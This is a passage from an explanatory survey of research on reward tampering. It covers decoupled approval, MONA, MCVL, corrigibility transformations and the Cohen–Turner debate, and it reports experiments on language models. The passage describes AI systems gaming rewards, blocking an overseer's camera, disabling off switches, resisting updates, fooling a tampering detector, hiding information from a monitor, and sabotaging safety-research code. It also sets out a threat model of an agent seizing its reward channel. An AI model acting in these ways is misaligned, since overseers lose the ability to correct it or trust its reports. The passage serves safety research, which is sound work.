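Here, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent more likely to choose k. An ordinary algorithm uses the same rule with k = a, so the agent always receives a rating of the action it has just taken.

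Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next reading. At first, the agent chooses each with probability 0.5. With the ordinary rule, it observes 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With the decoupled rule, half of all readings are 10 too high, whichever action the agent asked about. The average reading is 1 + 5 = 6 for "work" and 0 + 5 = 5 for "tamper". The difference is 1, as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to work.

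This holds in general because a and k are independent. The corruption contributes

E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the average update. The second factor is always zero, since a policy's probabilities add up to 1 and making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. They prove a similar result for Q-learning, but there the algorithm must correct for the fact that the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, it can converge to tampering.

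This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering, but only if the tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the agent asked about. If it replaced every rating with a constant, the agent would learn nothing. A more dangerous case is an action that raises only its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that tampering is a good idea.

Suppose tampering in the example adds 10 only to ratings of "tamper". If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating is 10p for "tamper" and 1 for "work". The agent learns to tamper at p = 0.5, but it learns to work if p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that their guarantees may still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove this. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

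### Results with neural networks

In Uesato and colleagues' main experiment, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also unlock a room with a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
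| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. The best decoupled agent matched this rate. Ordinary approval, without decoupling, already achieved much of the improvement over ordinary RL. Agents that learned from it did not seek out the blocks, but they picked them up if they came across them while collecting apples. The decoupled agents mostly ignored the blocks.

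Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering. They penalised the agent when the network detected it, and ended the episode if the network put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught all tampering by an ordinary RL agent that it had not seen before. But when they trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

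In these experiments, a network that had already learned the task from true rewards supplied the approval, so the feedback was accurate and unlimited. The agents needed roughly 100 million training steps. A human supervisor could not provide that many ratings, and would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

### MONA

Approval can also prevent an agent from learning to set up tampering several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that would not be enough separately. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets the multi-step kind. At each step, the agent maximises

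r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary RL agent would add all the rewards from later steps, which reinforces early actions that make later cheating possible. With MONA, later rewards never reinforce earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the present state and the approval it gets for it, for example by misleading the overseer about its current action.

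They compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, giving both the same feedback. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem, and then a solution that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model got a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
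- **Loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than identical Welsh ones, and used the tone to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
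- **Camera.** An agent in a grid received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent delivered one box and stopped.

In the loans experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't explain why the model hid it. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, and the model still used tone instead of stating the nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. In the programming experiment, they told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and this instruction may have affected what it learned.

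The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loans experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to decide "correctly". Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing its outcome. However, outcomes then can't correct a mistaken forecast during training.

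MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. In a 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In theory, the method can still find the best policy if the overseer's forecasts equal the true long-term value of each action. If the forecasts equal the value of continuing as a human expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With less accurate forecasts, the agent in the camera experiment had to look several steps ahead to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues still found a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

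The MONA paper advised against using the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct their reward hacking. The method doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer to each test. Multi-step hacks can also still occur, because an action that makes one possible may win approval for another reason.

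### What the two approaches assume

Belief-based rewards and current-reward-function optimisation assume that the agent has a good predictive model and a reward function that interprets the model correctly. The agent can then plan any distance ahead and find unexpected solutions. But an unexpected plan may also lead the agent to belief states unlike any the designer used to train or check the reward function.

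Decoupled approval and MONA work with standard learning algorithms and don't require anyone to interpret a neural network's beliefs. They rely instead on the supervisor's forecasts. Decoupled approval also works only if tampering affects all ratings equally, and MONA only if each step is small enough for the supervisor to judge. The agent gives up plans whose value the supervisor can't foresee, even if they are better.

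Both approaches are meant to stop the agent's action from changing the judgement that reinforces or selects it. Uesato and colleagues regard current-reward-function optimisation as another use of decoupling, because a simulated plan can't alter the function that evaluates it. Someone still has to make that judgement correctly, either by interpreting the agent's beliefs or by predicting the consequences of its actions. With MONA, this becomes harder as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more in a single step. The designer then has to make the steps shorter, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how short they would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

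## 2019–2026: Building the idea into learning algorithms

Everitt and Hutter's planner scores every possible policy by the states it would lead to. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, four possible moves over 40 steps give 4⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴, too many for any computer to check. Practical reinforcement learning avoids this search by learning a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state. These estimates come from the rewards the agent has observed, including any it got by tampering. Everitt and Hutter therefore named practical, scalable algorithms as an important next step, along with tests in settings where tampering is possible.

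### One value function for rocks, one for diamonds

The 2019 blog post by Everitt and colleagues describes an early test at the AI company DeepMind. Their version of the grid borrows from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player can change the rules by pushing words around. A word in the grid determines which objects bring reward. At first diamonds bring reward, as the user wants, but the grid contains more rocks. An agent therefore observes the most reward if it pushes the word so that rocks bring reward, then collects rocks.

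The researchers gave their agent two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. The word's current position determines which one the agent maximises. Pushing the word doesn't move any diamonds closer to the goal area, so an agent maximising the diamond function has no reason to push it, even if doing so would make many rocks count.

A standard RL agent quickly learned to push the word. It observed more reward than the agent with two value functions but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so a developer who looked only at observed reward would have chosen the wrong agent.

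This design requires the designer to know in advance which few quantities the reward could depend on. A reward function learned by a neural network has no such short list. Everitt and colleagues thought that most model-based algorithms could adopt current-reward-function optimisation fairly easily, but that model-free ones might be harder to convert.

The agent could also push the word by accident and would then start collecting rocks. Whether it learns to avoid such accidents depends on whether its value function accounts for the later change in behaviour.

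### Which algorithms anticipate a change

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines this question for agents whose chosen actions do not always take effect. It adds one element to the Markov decision process, the probability P(a | π, s) that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability can describe a supervisor who overrides a dangerous move, or a robot with a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation first.

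Three of the algorithms they compared learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ an action in that state. The algorithms differ in their choice of a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if something else then overrides it.
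- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place.

The fourth method, evolution strategies, varies the whole policy and favours the variants that collect the most reward, without making any such estimates.

Suppose an off switch stops a robot half the time on a certain square, and getting past the square is worth 10. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give the square a value of 10, because they calculate it as if the robot's next move will take effect. Empirical Sarsa gives it a value of 5. Only the robot trained with empirical Sarsa has a reason to disable the switch, and it will do so if the penalty for disabling it is less than 5.

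Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if nothing modified the agent's actions, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but the paper gives an example where they have none. Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This is a counterexample to earlier researchers' suspicion that the important difference was between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning.

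In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor ends the episode with a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column below follows from these rules.

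| Algorithm | Where it chooses to act | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would expect a reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by finding a policy that behaves well in simulation but exploits the flawed reward function in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the most desirable, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward function is faulty.

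They also trained agents in two small grids from an earlier set of safety tests. In one, the agent can disable its off switch, and in the other it can drink whisky, which brings a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two kinds disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

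Change-ignoring and change-considering agents differ in the same way. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce change-ignoring agents, and that some variants of Sarsa may produce change-considering ones. The designer can sometimes get both desired behaviours by choosing what the agent records. If the agent records the move it intended instead of the one it made, it treats its drunken stumbling as a property of the environment, and even Q-learning will teach it to avoid the whisky.

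Ignoring modifications does not remove the incentive to tamper with reward, because a Q-learning agent still learns from the reward it observes.

### Screening each new experience

Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski address this problem in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. An ordinary off-policy learner stores every experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. With Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the agent treats each experience as a possible modification of itself. It stores the experience only if learning from it would not make its future behaviour worse by its present standards.

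Those standards consist of two neural networks, a value function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent acts and observes a new experience. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience without further checks, which saves computation.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy learns from the replay buffer alone, and the other also learns from the new experience.
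3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states in a model of the environment. The score of a run is γ⁰R(s₀, a₀) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ), where n is the number of steps, R the present reward model and Q the present value function. Both networks stay fixed during the comparison.
4. If the policy trained with the new experience has at least as high an average score as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, the agent discards it and the environment starts again.
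5. The agent takes an ordinary training step on its buffer, which also updates the reward model.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that each parcel brings a reward of 1 and anything else brings 0. It then bumps into the depot's computer and receives a reward of 1 without a delivery. The copy that never learns of this event delivers six parcels and scores 6. The other copy learns to stay at the computer, which scores 0 under the current reward model, so the robot discards the experience. If the surprising reward had come from a new route that allowed a seventh delivery, the second copy would have scored 7 and the robot would have kept the experience.

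MCVL applies current-reward-function optimisation to learning instead of planning. The agent screens an experience only after acting, so it can still tamper while it explores. MCVL keeps it from learning to repeat the tampering, but this would not help where a single act of tampering does lasting damage.

The forecast in step 2 has to be long. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the agent before and after a single training step, but this did not reliably prevent it from exploiting false rewards. The agent's behaviour changes only once its value function scores the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model also scores it higher. Opryshko and colleagues therefore trained each copy for 500 to 7,500 steps in the four grids.

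### The 2ε guarantee

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for the decision in step 4. Let J(π) be the expected intended reward of policy π, and suppose the score of every policy under comparison is within ε of J(π). Then the agent

- rejects any experience that would lower J by more than 2ε,
- never rejects an experience that would raise J by 2ε or more, and
- loses at most 2ε by accepting an experience.

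Suppose ε is 0.5 and the policy trained without the new experience has a true value of 6, so its score is at least 5.5. If the policy trained with it has a true value of 4.9, its score is at most 5.4 and the agent rejects the experience. If the true value is 5.2, the score could be as high as 5.7, so the agent may accept the experience and lose 0.8 in true value.

The size of ε depends on the errors in the two networks. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε_R for any action and the value function by at most ε_Q, and the model of the environment is exact, then

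ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q.

With γ = 0.95 and runs of 30 steps, as in most of the grids, an ε_R of 0.01 and an ε_Q of 1 make ε at most 0.37. With runs of 5 steps, the bound is 0.82, because the score depends more on the less accurate value function. In practice, short runs also sometimes gave an honest policy a lower score than one that stayed put and exploited the false reward, because the honest policy had to cross several low-reward states before it reached a good one.

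The condition on ε_R is hard to meet because it compares the reward model with the intended reward in every state, including those where the agent has tampered. Opryshko and colleagues do not claim that training will make ε small, although they expect the two scores to share many errors that cancel out in the comparison. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and small losses could add up because the reward model and value function change between decisions.

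### Seven tasks with a false source of reward

The experiments used four grids and three simulated robots.

| Task | Intended behaviour | False source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | A cell at the bottom gives 5 at each press, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The penalty applies only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time |
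| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes that dry out at random | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Keeping the arm in a small region for 15 steps gives a single bonus of 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Fast movement with hard impacts gives a bonus of 10 times the contact force |
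| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running fast with the front close to the ground gives a bonus |

Before the test, every agent trained on experiences without false rewards. For the grids, these came from safe versions of the environments, such as one without the bucket. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered a bonus. Opryshko and colleagues then compared MCVL with three other agents: the same learning algorithm without screening, an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward, and a "Frozen" agent that stopped learning before the test. They trained each agent ten times with different random seeds.

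The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle on all seven tasks, although it never received the intended reward. The Frozen agent did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL did not succeed simply by not learning. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the 5 does not interfere with pushing the box up, MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy.

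In Box Moving, an agent that was not first trained on experiences without false rewards did no better than the ordinary learner. Some runs succeeded after 100 steps of this training and all succeeded after 300, even though most of these agents had not yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

A common alternative penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any weight on this penalty would make the Oracle's policy score higher than both the Frozen policy and the one that exploits false rewards. No weight did so for any of the ten seeds in Rocks and Diamonds, and in Box Moving one did for at most six. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit often also ruled out the Oracle's improvements.

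Screening also made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The time rose from 75 to 135 minutes for Reacher, from 68 to 206 for Ant and from 65 to 272 for HalfCheetah.

### How much the screening contributes

To separate the effect of the screening from that of the reward model, Opryshko and colleagues trained agents without screening, using a reward model frozen after the preparation. These agents matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks, so in most of the experiments it was enough to learn a reward function before the agent could tamper and then keep using it.

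The clearest evidence for the screening comes from Absent Supervisor. The agents with a frozen reward model did far worse than the Oracle, and nine of the ten scored below the Oracle's worst run, while MCVL matched the Oracle. In one run of Ant, an agent with a frozen model exploited errors in it, driving the predicted reward far above anything achievable while the agent's walking collapsed. Tomato Watering was the other task where the frozen model failed, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers gave only MCVL an accurate model of the environment.

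MCVL needs this model because the bucket is a case of input tampering. A policy that uses the bucket scores badly only if the simulated runs track the real tomatoes. If the model also showed every tomato as watered, the policy would get a high score. The main experiments used the environment's true rules for these runs on all seven tasks. The researchers tested a learned model only in Box Moving, where it worked equally well.

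The need for clean data also limits the method. To build a safe version of an environment, a designer has to know which feature to remove, and random behaviour is safe only when the exploit is hard to find by chance. The preparation must also resemble the later task. Raising the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became inaccurate and the agent rejected harmful experiences less consistently.

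MCVL can't detect a fault that the reward model has already learned. The boat that circled a lagoon to hit the same targets is an example. If the reward model has learned that hitting a target is good, a policy that hits more targets scores higher, and the agent will accept the experiences that lead to that policy.

The same mechanism can block a correction. Suppose the preparation mistakenly teaches an agent to collect rocks, and the designer then changes the rewards to favour diamonds. The copy that learns from the new rewards collects diamonds. The old reward model scores this poorly, so the agent discards the evidence of its mistake. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. The designer can still switch off the screening or retrain the reward model, since MCVL gives the agent no reason to resist either change.

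### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused an update

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, modifies the objective so that the agent accepts changes to its goal. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, as part of its choice of action. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. The designer next rewards each action with the value the agent predicts for it if it refuses updates, and adds a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them:

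reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing from keeping its goal for later.

In Hudson's example, an agent can walk directly to a target, crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 6 if the agent refuses to shut down and 3 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 4 either way. An ordinary agent takes the direct route and refuses. If the designer forbids refusals, it takes the detour, because 4 is more than 3. With the new objective and a bonus of 0.1, the direct route is worth 6.1 if the agent accepts shutdown and 6 if it refuses, and the detour is worth at most 4.1, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

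Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal, as long as the goal does not include the agent having a particular goal. Like MONA, the method rewards an action with a forecast of its later value, but the agent makes the forecast, so a human overseer does not have to recognise a good plan. The method does not discourage an action that blocks updates without reducing the agent's reward, so the designer must ensure that interfering with the update channel always reduces it at least a little.

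In grid experiments, agents trained the standard way resisted updates, while agents trained on the transformed goals accepted them. Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to language models, which made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. This second test used only instructions, so it doesn't show how training on the transformed reward would affect the models.

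### Learners that fail when tampering is not worth it

Results about incentives describe the best policy for an objective, but a practical learner may never find that policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example in which the best policy completes the task, but PPO, a standard algorithm, usually fails to learn it once the agent can tamper.

In one of the tasks, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It receives a reward for this task, and it also has three needs, which grow over time and can be relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs. At each step, the agent receives a further reward equal to the fall in D. Over an episode, these further rewards add up to D at the start minus D at the end. Each need starts at 0.5, so their total cannot exceed 3 × 0.5²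 = 0.75.

Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering. An agent that uses it at the start of an episode gets the full 0.75 at once, but can't get more than that if it does nothing else. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, brings 0.976 for the task alone. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a solution worth more than 0.75 in total, even after allowing for needs that grow on the way. The best policy uses the extra action once or twice and still reaches the goal.

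PPO learned the first task in 71 of 80 runs without the extra action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, it succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it. The agents that failed did not become skilled at tampering either, since their choices stayed close to random. In one configuration of the first task, PPO succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when each use of the extra action carried a penalty of 0.01, but in all 20 when the penalty was 0.1.

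## 2022–2026: Do trained systems pursue reward?

The case against RL agents assumes that an agent trained with reward will plan for reward. This is true of AIXI by definition, because its formula picks the action with the highest expected reward. A neural network trained with PPO contains no such formula. Training adjusts its weights in ways that tend to increase reward, but this can stop far short of the best policy, as it did with Metoyer's agents. In 2022, two works reached opposite conclusions about what more capable trained systems will pursue.

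### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If the designers send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that sending the reward did, and no observation can refute this.

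Cohen explains the argument with an example in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The definition of the reward contains no mistake for the agent to exploit.

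The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit the past perfectly if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent drops the distal model. From then on, it gains most by controlling what the camera sees.

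The proximal model resembles the candidate utility functions that the designer has to exclude in value reinforcement learning. Cohen's argument describes what an advanced agent would do if nobody excluded such hypotheses. It rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information about which hypothesis is right.
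3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat people in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the experiment, and the last two lead to conflict with people. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still make future reward more certain. Cohen gives the example of defending the camera against comets. However small the remaining risk, the agent will use more energy to reduce it, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

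An illustrative calculation shows how the second and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step from honest work and gives the proximal model a probability of p. The experiment uses up one step. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then give itself 1 on every remaining step. With 1,000 steps left, the experiment pays if

999p + 0.6 × 999(1 − p) > 600,

which holds for any p above 0.0015. With only five steps left, p must exceed 0.375. A short planning horizon therefore makes the experiment less attractive, and this is one reason for methods such as MONA. Cohen doesn't regard the second assumption as inevitable either, since he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

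Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be interfered with. Cohen expects such a program to spend no time on the second hypothesis. An agent that works with cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

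In the interview, one of the hosts suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can account for these cases. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can conclude that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

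He doubts that the argument applies to moderately capable agents. People would switch off an agent that did anything alarming, so tampering would reduce its reward unless it could also prevent them from intervening. That weaker systems don't openly tamper is therefore poor evidence against his argument.

### Reward as a cause of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward does not mean the agent will aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to doing the task when it can have only one. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The essay is mainly about model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE.

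In REINFORCE, whose update rule decoupled approval adapts, the reward determines how strongly each update favours the action just taken. The network does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each reward leads to an update that strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as recognising trash and steering towards it. The update would strengthen a reward-predicting computation only if that computation had contributed to the robot's choice. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the robot must want reward.

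The robot may later learn what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing, since training has strengthened its decisions about trash and not about the button. The robot might also avoid the button because it foresees that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to collect less trash. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation applied to a learned goal. If Turner is right, reinforcement learning can produce something like a utility agent, but nobody will have written down its utility function.

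Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show that a trained system will pursue reward, because they usually require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Suppose the network gives pressing the button a probability of one in a billion at each step. Over 100 million training steps, the expected number of presses is 0.1, so the agent will probably never press it, in which case no update will reinforce pressing. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

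Another argument that training produces reward optimisers is that it selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. If a robot's goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people do not make that their main aim.

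### Replies on both sides

A commenter on Turner's essay argued that training does tend to favour systems that aim at reward, because no practical reward signal matches the task exactly. Suppose the delivery robot's counter adds an extra 3 for some useless action in one episode out of a hundred. A policy that seeks reward will then average 0.03 more per episode than one that seeks only to deliver parcels. The commenter expects gradient descent to find such advantages over time if the system understands its situation well enough.

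Turner answered that updates mostly refine what a network already represents. To get through a maze, an agent needs to tell walls from exits, but it doesn't need to model the part of the computer where the reward arrives. The 0.03 advantage matters only if some computation about reward already affects the agent's choices.

Turner also argued that an agent could keep training from changing its goal. In the example, past training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, so it stays out of the maze and never receives that update. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict the update should also be able to predict the reward. The commenter would bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, goes for the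 blueberry. A third pointed out that planning agents also rely on learned value functions, which can disagree with the reward.

The answer depends on how the agent scores the futures it predicts. The blueberry is worth 100 raspberries if the agent uses predicted reward, but may be worth nothing if it uses values learned from raspberries alone. Modification-Considering Value Learning deliberately builds in a check based on learned values, whereas Turner expects some agents to acquire similar behaviour without anyone designing it.

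Cohen responded to Turner's view in the Hear This Idea interview. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. It can't know in advance what counts as success in the next game, so it has to find out from the score. Whether or not we say that it wants reward, it treats some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with those observations. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person could unless the system was trying to get it.

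He considers evolution a weak comparison because it works slowly and learns only from real lives. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate such unusual situations and correct the agent's behaviour in them before they occur.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Cohen would say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. He accepts that these descriptions can mean the same thing. The factual question is whether training leaves a system with a strong enough bias towards the task to pursue it instead of reward. Cohen's video-game argument is most persuasive for systems that keep receiving a score while they work. It is weaker for systems that are no longer trained or shown a score, although Cohen expects these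 to be less useful.

In a note added in 2025, Turner concedes that the original essay overlooked how language models begin reinforcement learning. They have already been trained on a great deal of text, including text about rewards and tests, so they can think about reward from the start, and training on human feedback may reinforce those thoughts. Turner still considers the question an empirical one.

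### Raising a score without wanting it

If a system raises its score by tampering, training may have reinforced only that particular behaviour, as it would any other that increased the reward. To find out what the system aims at, researchers have to test it in situations where doing the task and getting the reward require different actions, and see which it chooses.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether training that rewards milder forms of gaming leads to tampering. They trained a language model on a series of environments that rewarded flattery and then more serious misconduct. They then put it in an environment where it could change the program that computed its reward, which it had not been trained to do. It changed the program in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model that had not gone through the series never did so in 100,000 trials. The trained model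 had learned something more general than the misconduct it was rewarded for, but the experiment doesn't show whether it had learned a desire for reward or a habit of breaking rules.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat in coding environments, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other settings. It cooperated with malicious users, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The coding environments did not reward cooperation with malicious users, so a goal of getting reward doesn't explain all of this behaviour.

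When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the misconduct mostly did not spread to other settings. Similar rewards for similar behaviour thus produced models with different dispositions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe giving such permission as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects.

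Self-grading gives a model direct control of its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) assume that manipulating the grade is always possible and earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r_task, which is less than 1. They prove that manipulation is then the best policy, since an agent loses at least 1 − r_task for each step it spends on honest work instead.

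They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of these conditions:

- **Control.** The model only did the task, and an external measure of quality determined its reward.
- **Honest.** The model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
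- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade of its own answer was its reward.

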